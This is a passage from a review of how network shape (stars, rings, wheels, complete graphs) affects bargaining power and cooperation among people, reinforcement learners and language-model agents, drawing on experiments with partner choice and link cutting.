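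Balanced outcomes predict this too. In a complete graph of four, suppose a deal with the central agent is worth 24 points and a deal between any two others is worth v, where v is at most 24. The central agent then gets 24 − v/2, and each of the others gets v/2. If v is 24, everyone gets 12. If v is 8, the central agent gets 20 and the others get 4 each. If v is 0, the others gain nothing from dealing with one another, so the graph works like a star and the central agent gets all 24 points. The same formula holds for larger complete graphs and wheels if the number of agents is even and, in a wheel, each deal along the rim is worth v.

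In *Bargaining in Stationary Networks*, Manea finds that an agent's power depends on its partners' alternatives, so it can't be judged by counting links. In his model, a random pair of linked agents bargains in each period, and new agents replace any two that reach a deal. The hub of a five-agent star takes part in every round of bargaining, and each leaf in only a quarter of them. If all agents are very patient, the hub therefore gets 80% of each deal, four times the leaf's share. With 31 leaves, the hub gets about 97%. On the ring, the wheel and the complete graph, each agent in a deal gets about half.

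Patience can also give a bargainer an advantage. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2010) cites an experiment in which more patient people earned more, and extends balanced outcomes to agents with unequal bargaining power. In the one-deal star, however, a leaf gains nothing by being more patient, because the hub's alternative is already worth the full 24 points and there is nothing left to divide.

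### Do people and simple learners reach these outcomes?

Experiments with people support this pattern, though the shares are often less extreme. Researchers distinguish strong-power networks, where some positions can exclude others and take most of the points, from weak-power networks, where earnings are more equal. Neuhofer and colleagues report that strong positions earned more in a 1993 experiment by Yamagishi and Cook, as theory predicted. They also describe a 2012 finding by Willer and colleagues that power differences shrink as networks become denser, which fits the comparison of the star with the wheel and the complete graph.

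A line of four people, A–B–C–D, is an intermediate case. In the balanced outcome, A and D get 8 points each, and B and C get 16 each. Linking A to D would close the line into a ring and make equal shares of 12 possible, so B could lose 4 points because of a link between two other people. *Bargaining and Network Structure* (Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette, 2005) reports a similar effect in an experiment with buyers and sellers, where a new link could change the earnings of people it didn't connect.

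Real bargaining doesn't start near these predictions. *The South Carolina Network Exchange Datasets* (Skvoretz, 2016) describes experiments with students from 1989 to 1998. In one recorded run on a line of four, A first offered B 9 of the 24 points. B asked for 22 about two seconds later and soon raised this to 23.

Weak agents can also join forces. In a 1984 experiment by Cook and Gillmore that Neuhofer and colleagues describe, two weak participants could form a coalition against a stronger one. They did so more often when the imbalance was greater, and the coalition and the strong participant then divided the points almost equally. The leaves of a star could likewise join against the hub by refusing to undercut each other, but each leaf outside the current deal would be tempted to undercut the others.

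Inequality also depends on whether people bargain. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared binding agreements with exchanges in which people give help without knowing whether they will get any back. It predicted that powerful people would use their power less in the second case, and the results partly supported its predictions. The supply chain agents' exchanges are of the second kind, since the agents can't negotiate how many repairs each will do.

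Most learning agents in this field are much simpler than those in the supply chain. Bonacich (2011), in *Exchange Networks*, simulates agents that raise their offers after missing out on a deal and lower them after making one. In a five-agent star where each leaf is equally likely to get the deal, a leaf misses out in three rounds out of four, so its offers tend to rise. The hub always has a willing partner, so it keeps lowering its offers. This happens even if the agents know nothing about the graph.

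Agents that respond to their alternatives approach the same result quickly. Suppose each leaf offers the hub the best offer another leaf made in the last round, plus half of the remaining points. The offers rise from 0 to 12, 18, 21 and 22.5, approaching 24. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* shows that agents who adjust their offers using only local information quickly reach balanced outcomes where these exist. No balanced outcome exists on the five-agent ring, wheel or complete graph.

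## Which shapes appear when agents choose their own partners?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers fixed the links, and an agent had to keep its neighbours however badly they treated it. If agents can also learn whom to play, their learning shapes the graph. *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2013) studies a simple case in which agents see no history. Each agent learns how often to cooperate and how often to approach each of the others.

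Two agents play only when they choose each other. If A picks B 60% of the time and B picks A half the time, they play 30% of the time. An agent makes the same move against everyone it plays.

The probabilities follow the same kind of equation as those of the Boltzmann learners on fixed graphs, but there is now an equation for choosing a partner as well as one for choosing an action. The equations are coupled because agent A's reward from choosing agent B depends on how often B cooperates and how often B chooses A, both of which change as B learns.

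### Three agents

In Kianercy and Galstyan's example, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim 0. If an agent without a game earns 0, all agents that play end up defecting, so each game pays 2. For three agents there are four kinds of equilibrium:

| Network | Rewards | Stable without exploration? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pair and an isolated agent | 2, 2 and 0 | Yes |
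| A star, with both leaves always choosing the hub | hub 2, leaves share 2 | Yes |
| An even triangle, with everyone choosing both others equally | 1 each | No |
| A circle of unreturned choices (A picks B, B picks C, C picks A) | 0 each | Only if isolation pays more than playing |

The hub of the star earns 2 because whichever leaf it picks has also picked the hub. A leaf plays only when the hub picks it, so a leaf that the hub picks a quarter of the time earns 0.5. The hub has no reason to prefer either leaf, and any split of its picks between them is an equilibrium.

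Leaves in a star earn as much on average as agents in an evenly connected network, so the hub's advantage doesn't reduce their payoffs. In an even triangle, each agent's choice is returned only half the time, so an agent earns 1, the same as a leaf that the hub chooses half the time. This also holds for larger groups. With five agents, everyone earns 0.5 in an evenly connected network, while in a star the hub earns 2 and the leaves average 0.5. The hub also doesn't exploit anyone in the sense used here, since nobody cooperates.

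The even triangle is unstable because agents favor partners who choose them more often. Suppose A starts to choose B 60% of the time and C 40%. Choosing A is now worth 1.2 to B, while choosing C is still worth 1, so B chooses A more often, which gives A more reason to choose B. Both then choose C less often, and C ends up isolated or attached to one of them as a leaf.

In simulations with more agents, Kianercy and Galstyan found that the stable networks consisted of separate stars. Small stars were more common than large ones, so learning doesn't usually connect all the agents to a single hub. The smallest star is a pair, in which both agents earn 2.

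Exploration reverses the result above a critical rate, where the three agents always end up in the even triangle because random choices keep breaking up the attachments that would otherwise reinforce themselves. With the payoffs above, Kianercy and Galstyan's stability formulas imply that the triangle becomes stable against small disturbances at an exploration rate of about 0.375. Agents still defect about 93% of the time at that rate, so exploration removes the hub at rates far below those needed for much cooperation.

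### When anyone can choose anyone

Agents that can see others' past moves have a reason to prefer cooperators. Son and colleagues tested this with the same kind of learners that mostly defected on dense graphs with random opponents. In each round, each of 32 agents picked one of the other 31 to play, and the chosen agent could not refuse. A separate neural network chose the opponent based on the candidates' last one, five or ten moves. In half of the six settings, agents also saw a code identifying each opponent. Son and colleagues ran each setting with 20 random seeds for 200,000 rounds.

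An agent that nobody chooses plays one game per round, and an agent that everyone chooses plays 32. If all the others chose the same agent, the encounters would form a star. In the runs that Son and colleagues illustrate, the popular agents mostly cooperated, while agents that mainly exploited others went unchosen. Cooperators thus become hubs, but they attract agents that try to exploit them as well as agents that cooperate.

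Without identity codes, mutual cooperation became widespread, and its final level did not differ significantly whether agents saw one, five or ten past moves. It spread more slowly when they saw five or ten, peaking only after about 100,000 rounds, whereas with one move it rose within the first 50,000. A defector that sees only one move can't tell an agent that always cooperates from a retaliator that happened to cooperate last time. If it sees more, it can look for victims with no defections on record, and move on to another when one starts to retaliate.

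Identity codes made a large difference when agents saw only one move. Mutual cooperation reached about 40% of encounters early on, then fell to about 20% and kept declining slowly, ending below the 25% expected if both agents chose by coin toss. When agents saw five or ten moves, mutual cooperation was above 50% and no longer clearly different from the settings without identity codes.

This is surprising because an agent that recognises its opponents should be harder to exploit. It can punish one defector without punishing everybody else, which a hub with a single policy cannot do. Son and colleagues explain the result by how much each side has to learn. Few agents choose a defector, so it mostly plays the one victim it picked and only has to learn to defect against that victim. A popular cooperator meets many visitors and has to learn whether to retaliate against each one. With one visible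 move, identity codes increase the number of situations an agent can face from 2 to 62. Longer histories help because agents can then respond to a type of behaviour instead of learning about each opponent separately.

Son and colleagues gave the codes to both the playing and the choosing networks, so their experiment can't show which use reduced cooperation. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 30 agents could tell candidates apart when choosing a partner, but responded only to the partner's last known move when playing. More than 90% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. This suggests that the codes reduced cooperation in the first experiment because agents had to learn a separate way of playing against each opponent.

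The same experiment shows that partner choice supports cooperation only when agents have enough information about each other. When agents remembered only what others had done to them, exploitation became the most common outcome. Letting one randomly chosen agent watch each game was enough to produce the high level of cooperation. An exploiter known only to its victims can keep finding new ones, but with one observer per game, other agents gradually learn about it.

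### Learning to drop defectors

Cooperators become hubs in these experiments partly because they can't refuse new partners. In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, by Fan, Leung and Turrini, by contrast, both agents must agree to form a link, and either can cut it. The 100 agents start in a complete graph and learn when to cut a link, when to accept a stranger and how to play. They receive no direct reward for changing links.

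When agents made as many link decisions as they played games, they first learned to defect, then learned to drop defectors and keep cooperators, a rule known as out-for-tat. Tit for tat spread only after that, and defectors began to cooperate because they were running out of partners to exploit. Fan and colleagues argue that out-for-tat is easier to learn because it brings relief sooner, and that it protects agents while they discover tit for tat. Russell, Leung and Turrini found a similar order among agents that know nothing about a new partner. These agents defect and stay at first, and learn in later rounds to leave defectors.

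Cooperation depended on how fast the links could change:

| Link decisions per game | Final cooperation |
| --- | --- |
| None (fixed complete graph) | below 20% |
| 0.001 | about 95% |
| 0.01 to 0.06 | about 40% |
| 0.2 or more | 100% |

The high value in the second row looks odd, since agents there could hardly react to a defector. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the very sparse network that formed as agents learned mostly to cut links, which separated defectors from their victims. The process was slow, but 200,000 episodes of 1,500 games each were enough for each of the 4,950 pairs to come up for a decision about 60 times on average. At the intermediate speeds, defectors kept more neighbours.

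The average number of neighbours fell sharply at every speed. At the three faster speeds that Fan and colleagues plotted, agents that always cooperated had fewer links than the others for much of the training. Cooperators gain partners when a chosen agent can't refuse the link, but lose partners when it can.

*To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, by Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, models 1,000 agents that can cut links with their partners. The number of links stays the same because one of the two separated agents immediately gets a random new partner. Agents learn only when to cut links, and they copy whether to cooperate or defect from successful neighbours. Out-for-tat became the dominant rule, and cooperation reached 100% if links changed fast enough compared with behaviour. When links changed more slowly, some agents kept every partner, even those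 that defected, and this loyalty held cooperation back. Full cooperation was also harder to reach when agents had more neighbours, since each cooperator then had more defectors to get rid of.

Agents can also avoid a neighbour without cutting the link. Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a square grid. Each agent decided which of its four neighbours to play, and a game took place only if both wanted it. Early in training, pairs of cooperators played 77% of the time and pairs of defectors 45%. If the two agents in a pair decided independently, cooperators accepted each other about 88% of the time and defectors about 67%, so a modest difference in willingness had a visible effect on who played whom.

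In their game, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, a lone defector gets b, and all other outcomes give 0. Nearly everyone cooperated up to b = 1.2, but cooperation then fell from 98.7% to 29.4% as b rose to 1.26. With these payoffs, a cooperator earns 0 whether it plays a defector or refuses, so refusing punishes the defector by denying it b without reducing the cooperator's own payoff. Training also compared each agent's results with the average payoff of the other action across the whole population, so the agents didn't learn to cooperate from their own rewards alone.

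### Can hubs cooperate if they can drop exploiters?

On fixed networks, Ku and colleagues found that hubs hardly cooperated. Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, found the opposite when links could change often. Their networks of 50,000 agents start with a few large hubs and an average of four neighbours per agent. At regular intervals, an agent that cooperated while its neighbour defected may replace that neighbour. The agent learns whether to do so, but a programmed rule then directs it to an agent that behaves like itself.

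When agents could rewire after every round, cooperation exceeded 90% in most of the milder dilemmas, and hubs, the agents with many neighbours, reached full cooperation. When they could rewire only every 100 rounds, cooperation fell sharply in harsher dilemmas, and agents with few neighbours did especially badly. When they could rewire only every 10,000 rounds, cooperation recovered somewhat in mild dilemmas, mainly among the hubs.

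Rewiring may not be the only reason the hubs cooperate. Weng and Lee's agents learn a separate response to each neighbour, while Ku and colleagues' agents make the same move against all of them. A hub that can respond to one exploiter without defecting against everyone else has less reason to give up on cooperation. Son and colleagues' identity results suggest that responding to neighbours separately isn't always enough, but Weng and Lee's agents also learn from every game with each neighbour and can cut ties with those that exploit them.

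Like Fan and colleagues, Weng and Lee found the least cooperation at intermediate speeds. The explanation can't be quite the same, since replacing a neighbour doesn't reduce the number of links. Weng and Lee suggest that hubs can slowly build good relationships if links last long enough, but at intermediate speeds they can neither do this nor escape quickly.

### How much protection does leaving give?

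Leaving a defector helps only if a better partner is available. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove this for agents that have no memory of past moves and play two rounds at a time. Mutual cooperation pays b, and defecting always earns c more than cooperating. If agents always keep their partner, or always switch, everyone ends up defecting. If pairs stay together only when both cooperate, cooperating in the first round raises the chance of meeting cooperation in the second. It does so by exactly the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities. Cooperation therefore increases at first if

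b × variance > 2c.

The variance is 0 if all agents are alike and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when half of them always cooperate and half never do. The condition can therefore hold only if b exceeds 8c. (The paper gives 4c, which is the requirement for the first round alone.) Playing more rounds makes cooperation easier. Even agents that start out identical can learn to cooperate if they learn in large enough steps, because chance then makes them differ.

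The opposite rule, where pairs stay together only when both defect, works equally well over two rounds because a defector tends to stay paired with another defector. Under either rule, Russell and colleagues' simulations ended with a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors rather than cooperation everywhere.

A simple calculation shows why some defectors can survive. It uses the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the discount factor of 0.9 from the earlier example of how many defectors an agent can tolerate. If cooperators keep any partner that cooperates and leave any that defects, and a share q of the available partners are cooperators, a cooperator's expected total is 30q / (0.1 + 0.9q). A defector gets a new partner every round, so its expected total is 10(1 + 4q).

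| Available partners that cooperate | Cooperator's total | Defector's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10.3 | 12 |
| 25% | 23.1 | 20 |
| 50% | 27.3 | 30 |

Cooperating is the better choice when q is between about 7% and 40%. Above that, defectors can survive by exploiting one new victim after another, so cooperators and defectors can coexist. But each victim loses only one round to each defector it meets.

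A leaf in a fixed star doesn't have this protection. If the hub always defects, the leaf's best response is also to defect, for a total of 10. In the most unequal of Fujimoto and Kaneko's stable states, the victim accepts 7/6 per round, or about 11.7 in total, because its only alternative is mutual defection. If it could leave, it would do better by defecting elsewhere if more than about 4% of the available partners were cooperators, or by cooperating if more than about 6% were. The exploiter would then have to offer its victim more to keep it.

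Fan and colleagues don't let an agent cut its last link, so that no agent becomes completely isolated. In their model, a leaf could leave the hub only after finding a second partner willing to accept it.

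## Do people and language-model agents respond to the graph in the same way?

The evidence is mixed on whether sparse graphs or hubs have a general effect on cooperation, one that appears in people and language models as well as in reinforcement learners. In the largest experiment, people cooperated about equally often on two very different networks, but in another they kept cooperating on a ring only if their neighbours stayed the same. Among language-model agents, the choice of model can affect cooperation more than the network does.

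### Two experiments with people

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 1,229 Spanish secondary-school students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma online. On a square grid, 625 students had four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, students chose one move to play against all their neighbours, then saw each neighbour's move and earnings. Mutual cooperation paid each player 7, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and all other outcomes paid 0.

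On both networks, cooperation started at about 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then slowly approached 30% over 51 rounds. Models of agents that copy successful neighbours had predicted far more cooperation, especially on the network with hubs. Students with many neighbours didn't cooperate significantly more or less than students with few, although there were too few hubs to say much about them.

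The students responded to their neighbours' moves but not to their payoffs. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected mostly ignored their neighbours' cooperation or took advantage of it.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the network hardly affects cooperation among people who behave like this. Suppose a person who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.4 + 0.4x, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated, and a person who has just defected cooperates with probability 0.2. If cooperators and defectors have equally cooperative neighbours, x on average equals the overall cooperation rate, however many neighbours people have. Starting from 60%, cooperation then falls to 46%, 38% and 33% in the next three rounds and settles at about 29%. *Human behavior in Prisoner's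 Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted from a model with similar behaviour that cooperation would be the same on very different networks.

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) found that a fixed network can help people keep cooperating. They placed people on rings and linked each to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points, so b/c was 2, 4 or 6.

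In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each, as in an ordinary ring, and a b/c of 6. Cooperation stayed high when people kept their places and declined when they swapped places every round. In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in groups of about 24, covering every combination of the b/c values and numbers of neighbours tested. Cooperation levelled off if b/c was greater than the number of neighbours and kept falling if it wasn't, which matches the rule for agents that copy their neighbours.

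Where cooperation lasted, cooperators had more cooperative neighbours than defectors did. The calculation above assumes that this doesn't happen, so the results of the two experiments can both be right. A fixed network helps people cooperate only if cooperators end up next to one another and stay there.

### Why did cooperators not cluster among the Spanish students?

According to Rand and colleagues, most earlier experiments that found no benefit from a fixed network had a b/c ratio too low for the number of neighbours. This doesn't explain the Spanish result. When a game's payoffs don't split neatly into a benefit and a cost, the equivalent of b/c is

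(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S).

With the Spanish payoffs this is 17/3, or about 5.7, which is more than the grid's four neighbours.

Rand and colleagues offer two other explanations. Each Spanish network had only one run, and teenagers may have experimented more than older participants. The single-run explanation is not very convincing, because both runs ended at about the same low level. Experimentation is more plausible because the margin was small. In the favourable conditions of the online experiment, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time. In theory, even this much random switching raises the ratio needed with four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. Students who switched somewhat more often might have needed a ratio above 5.7.

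The length of the game could also matter. The 50-round experiment gave each player only two neighbours, while the conditions with four neighbours lasted 15 rounds. The evidence that people can sustain cooperation over many rounds is therefore strongest for the ordinary ring, and only when the benefit is high.

### Links for watching and punishing

Three experiments compare the ring, the star and the complete graph directly, though their links have a different meaning. All members of a four-person group share in a public good, whether or not they are linked. The links determine only whose contributions a person can see and, in two of the experiments, whom they can punish. With four people, the wheel is the same as the complete graph.

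In *An experimental analysis of team production in networks* (Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz, 2010), links carried only information. Each person received 50 units per round and chose how many to contribute. Every unit contributed paid 0.5 to each of the four group members, so the contributor lost 0.5 and the group as a whole gained 1. Groups and positions stayed the same for 20 rounds. The star was more efficient than the ring or the line. People tended to match the contributions they could see, which may have helped the star because all its leaves see the same person.

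*Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) added punishment. Its 264 participants received 25 tokens per round, and each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member. After seeing a neighbour's contribution, a participant could spend half a token to take one token from that neighbour. Participants kept their network positions for 15 rounds but joined a new group every round, so they had little chance to build relationships.

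People contributed 56% of their tokens in the complete graph. Contributions in the ring and the star weren't significantly different after the researchers accounted for differences between individuals. The star's hub contributed about as much as people in the complete graph, while the leaves contributed 49%. The hub punished more and earned less than people in the complete graph, who could also punish three others. We can't tell from this comparison whether the hub earned less than the leaves.

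The hub's extra punishing makes sense because nobody else can punish a leaf, while in a complete graph three people can share the punishing. People who contributed nothing were punished about equally often in both graphs (47% in the star and 48% in the complete graph), but more harshly in the star.

The star did better in *The Vertical Cooperative* (Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz, 2018), where people stayed in the same groups. Its members contributed about as much as people in the complete graph and more than people in the ring. The hub punished free-riders at its own expense. When leaves punished the hub, it contributed more instead of retaliating, and punished leaves also contributed more. People in the complete graph did retaliate, and people in the ring often punished cooperators.

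Fatas and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of the earlier punishment experiment to their fixed groups. Their groups had also first played 20 rounds without punishment, in which the star did better than the ring, so some of the star's advantage may have come from habits its members formed in those rounds.

Contributions also seem to depend on whether the leaves can see and punish the hub. Carpenter and colleagues tested a one-way star, in which the hub could see and punish the leaves but the leaves could not see or punish the hub. Contributions were much lower than in the two-way star. In an experiment by O'Gorman and colleagues, however, a one-way star produced about the same contributions as a complete graph. In that experiment, a randomly chosen member became the punisher each round, so no one held the power permanently.

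These human hubs resemble the hub in Gao and Ventresca's Harvest experiment, which sometimes seemed to police the leaves even though this lowered its own reward. But that hub's training reward included everyone's rewards, and the human hubs had no such incentive. Because they had a new group every round, a selfish person would never have paid to punish anyone.

### Language models in place of the Spanish students

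A language-model agent reads a description of the game and some recent moves, then replies with its own move. Researchers usually don't retrain the model during the game, so its behaviour changes only because the text it reads changes.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Spanish experiment with language models on the same two networks. Each agent saw its neighbours' last moves and payoffs. The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

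The researchers first tried nine downloadable models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families on the grid. The models cooperated at very different rates, and even altered versions of the same model behaved differently. Llama 4 came closest to the students, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests. The table gives average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

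| Network | Students | Llama 4 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Network with hubs, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, new neighbours every round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Network with hubs, new neighbours every round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

With fixed neighbours, Llama 4's cooperation, like the students', fell early and then levelled off, and it was about the same on the grid as on the network with hubs. Llama 4 was chosen because it resembled the students on the grid, so the similarity there is weak evidence, and the network with hubs is a better test.

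Changing neighbours had less similar effects on the students and Llama 4. The students cooperated about 8 percentage points less on both networks when their neighbours changed, though experience may explain part of the drop because they always played these rounds second. Llama 4 cooperated about 5 points less on the grid but 5 points more on the network with hubs.

The individual agents also resembled people less than the averages did. The Llama 4 agents varied less than the students, particularly on the grid, and often reacted more strongly to their neighbours' moves. On the fixed network with hubs, agents that cooperated at random at the students' average rate would have matched the spread of the students' individual cooperation better than Llama 4 did. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose by coin toss brought some results closer to the students', but the remaining agents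 still didn't respond to their neighbours as people did.

A model can therefore reproduce the finding that the network makes little difference without reproducing the behaviour that caused it in people. Using the model to predict what people would do on a star or a wheel is risky for that reason.

### Agents with assigned personalities

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) found larger differences between networks. Its 50 agents all ran the small model Llama 3.2 3B, and each had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. They played 20 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and could make a different move against each neighbour. When choosing a move against a neighbour, agents saw their past moves with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and how many of their neighbours had cooperated in the last round.

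The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated, which is lower than the share of cooperative moves. Clustering is the chance that two neighbours of the same agent are linked to each other.

| Network, about 4 neighbours on average | Clustering | Average path length | Mutual cooperation in three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular (exactly 4 each) | 0.09 | 3.04 | 48%, 65%, 52% |
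| Small-world, 10% of links moved | 0.34 | 3.64 | 46%, 63%, 51% |
| Small-world, 50% of links moved | 0.14 | 2.97 | 37%, 58%, 48% |
| Barabási–Albert (with hubs) | 0.26 | 2.50 | 42%, 55%, 46% |

Qiu concludes that tightly knit groups protect cooperation in the regular network and that long-range shortcuts let defectors break into these groups. The measurements contradict this, because the regular network had the least clustering of the four and a shorter average path than the first small-world network.

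A better explanation might be that all agents in the regular network have the same number of neighbours. Averaged over the three runs, cooperation was lower in networks where this number varied more. Weng and Lee's Q-learners also cooperated least on the only network where it could vary. But the pattern doesn't hold for all language models. With Gemma 3, mutual cooperation was highest on the network with hubs, at 18%, compared with 14% on the regular network. With Qwen 2.5, it was about 6% on both. The differences between runs of the same network were also larger than most of the differences between networks.

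Qiu then changed the personalities of the five best-connected agents in the network with hubs. Mutual cooperation was 67.5% when these agents had a sociable, caring personality, 28% when they had a commanding, goal-driven one, and 43.8% when personalities were random. The effect was in the same direction in all three runs.

This is good evidence that hubs matter, but the measure exaggerates their influence over others because a hub that defects rules out mutual cooperation on all its links. In a star, a hub that always defected would reduce the mutual cooperation rate to zero even if all the leaves always cooperated.

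The agents' cooperation also doesn't seem to come from reciprocity. When Qiu removed the record of past moves between two agents, cooperation hardly changed. When the agents no longer saw how many of their neighbours had cooperated, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25%. The agents seem to have followed their assigned personality and their neighbours' overall behaviour rather than their history with each one.

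### Language models that can change their links

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) let language models choose whether to keep, drop or add links. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds of a public goods game. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. Each group started on a small-world, Barabási–Albert or Erdős–Rényi network. Some groups used a single model, while others had two agents for each of four models.

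| | Small-world | Barabási–Albert | Erdős–Rényi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average neighbours at the start, mixed group | 6.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Average neighbours at the end, mixed group | 6.5 | 5.75 | 5 |
| Cooperation, mixed group | 66% | 70% | 76% |
| Cooperation, Mistral only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperation, Llama 3 only | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Cooperation, Gemma 3 only | 19% | 47% | 76% |
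| Cooperation, Phi 3 only | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the high cooperation on Erdős–Rényi networks to their random structure, but the number of links is at least as likely a cause. Agents in the mixed groups started with an average of 2.5 neighbours in that network and 6.25 in the small-world one, compared with 7 in a complete graph of eight agents. The order of the results is consistent with agents cooperating more when they have fewer neighbours, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the network's shape.

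The rules of the game may also have reduced cooperation on dense networks. An agent must defect if it can't afford to cooperate. With 6.25 neighbours, cooperating costs about 31 cents a round, so an agent that gets nothing back can cooperate for only three rounds. With 2.5 neighbours, it can cooperate for eight. Some of the defection on the small-world network may therefore have been forced.

The network had a very large effect on Gemma 3 and none on Mistral. Agents also responded to instructions, cooperating 65% of the time when these were neutral, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's. The increase under selfish instructions is surprising, since defecting always earns more in a single round. The agents may have cooperated to keep or attract partners, as cooperation does for some reinforcement learners that choose their own partners.

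### How much of this applies to reinforcement learners?

A common explanation for all these results is that a network does not affect cooperation by itself. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of models and experiments, concludes that the effect depends on how individuals change their strategies. For example, copying successful neighbours supports cooperation better than choosing the best response to their current moves. On this view, results from people should apply to reinforcement learners only if the two adjust their behaviour in similar ways.

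In some cases they do. Like the Yale students, the learners with a fixed aspiration level cooperated more on a ring with b/c = 6 if they kept their places. Rand and colleagues suggest a reason that could apply to both. If b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, a single cooperative neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating, so an agent that only tries to avoid a loss has no reason to stop. This can't be the full explanation for people, because cooperation declined in the Spanish game even though a cooperator could never lose anything. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) also attributes people's behaviour to how they learn.

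Q-learners are less similar to people. The Spanish students knew the payoffs from the start and played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, while Son and colleagues' agents had to discover the payoffs and trained for 100,000 rounds. The closest human equivalent may be an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel that Rand and colleagues describe. Its participants had to work out the payoffs from their own and their neighbours' results. Cooperation wasn't stable, although b/c was 5 and some participants had only four neighbours. Having to experiment may have broken up groups of cooperators, which could also happen to reinforcement learners that explore a lot.

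Unlike Q-learners, language models may also have learned about the prisoner's dilemma from their training data, and they follow instructions that have no counterpart in a Q-learner's reward. In the replication, Llama 4 was given only the last round, much as Son and colleagues' agents are given only an opponent's last move, but it couldn't learn from the results over thousands of games. All three studies used small or older models, so stronger current ones might behave differently.

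One can infer little about one kind of agent from another, and this is clearest for hubs. Ku and colleagues' Q-learning hubs rarely cooperated, while the Spanish students with many neighbours cooperated about as often as the other students. In Qiu's experiment, the result depended on which personality the hubs received.
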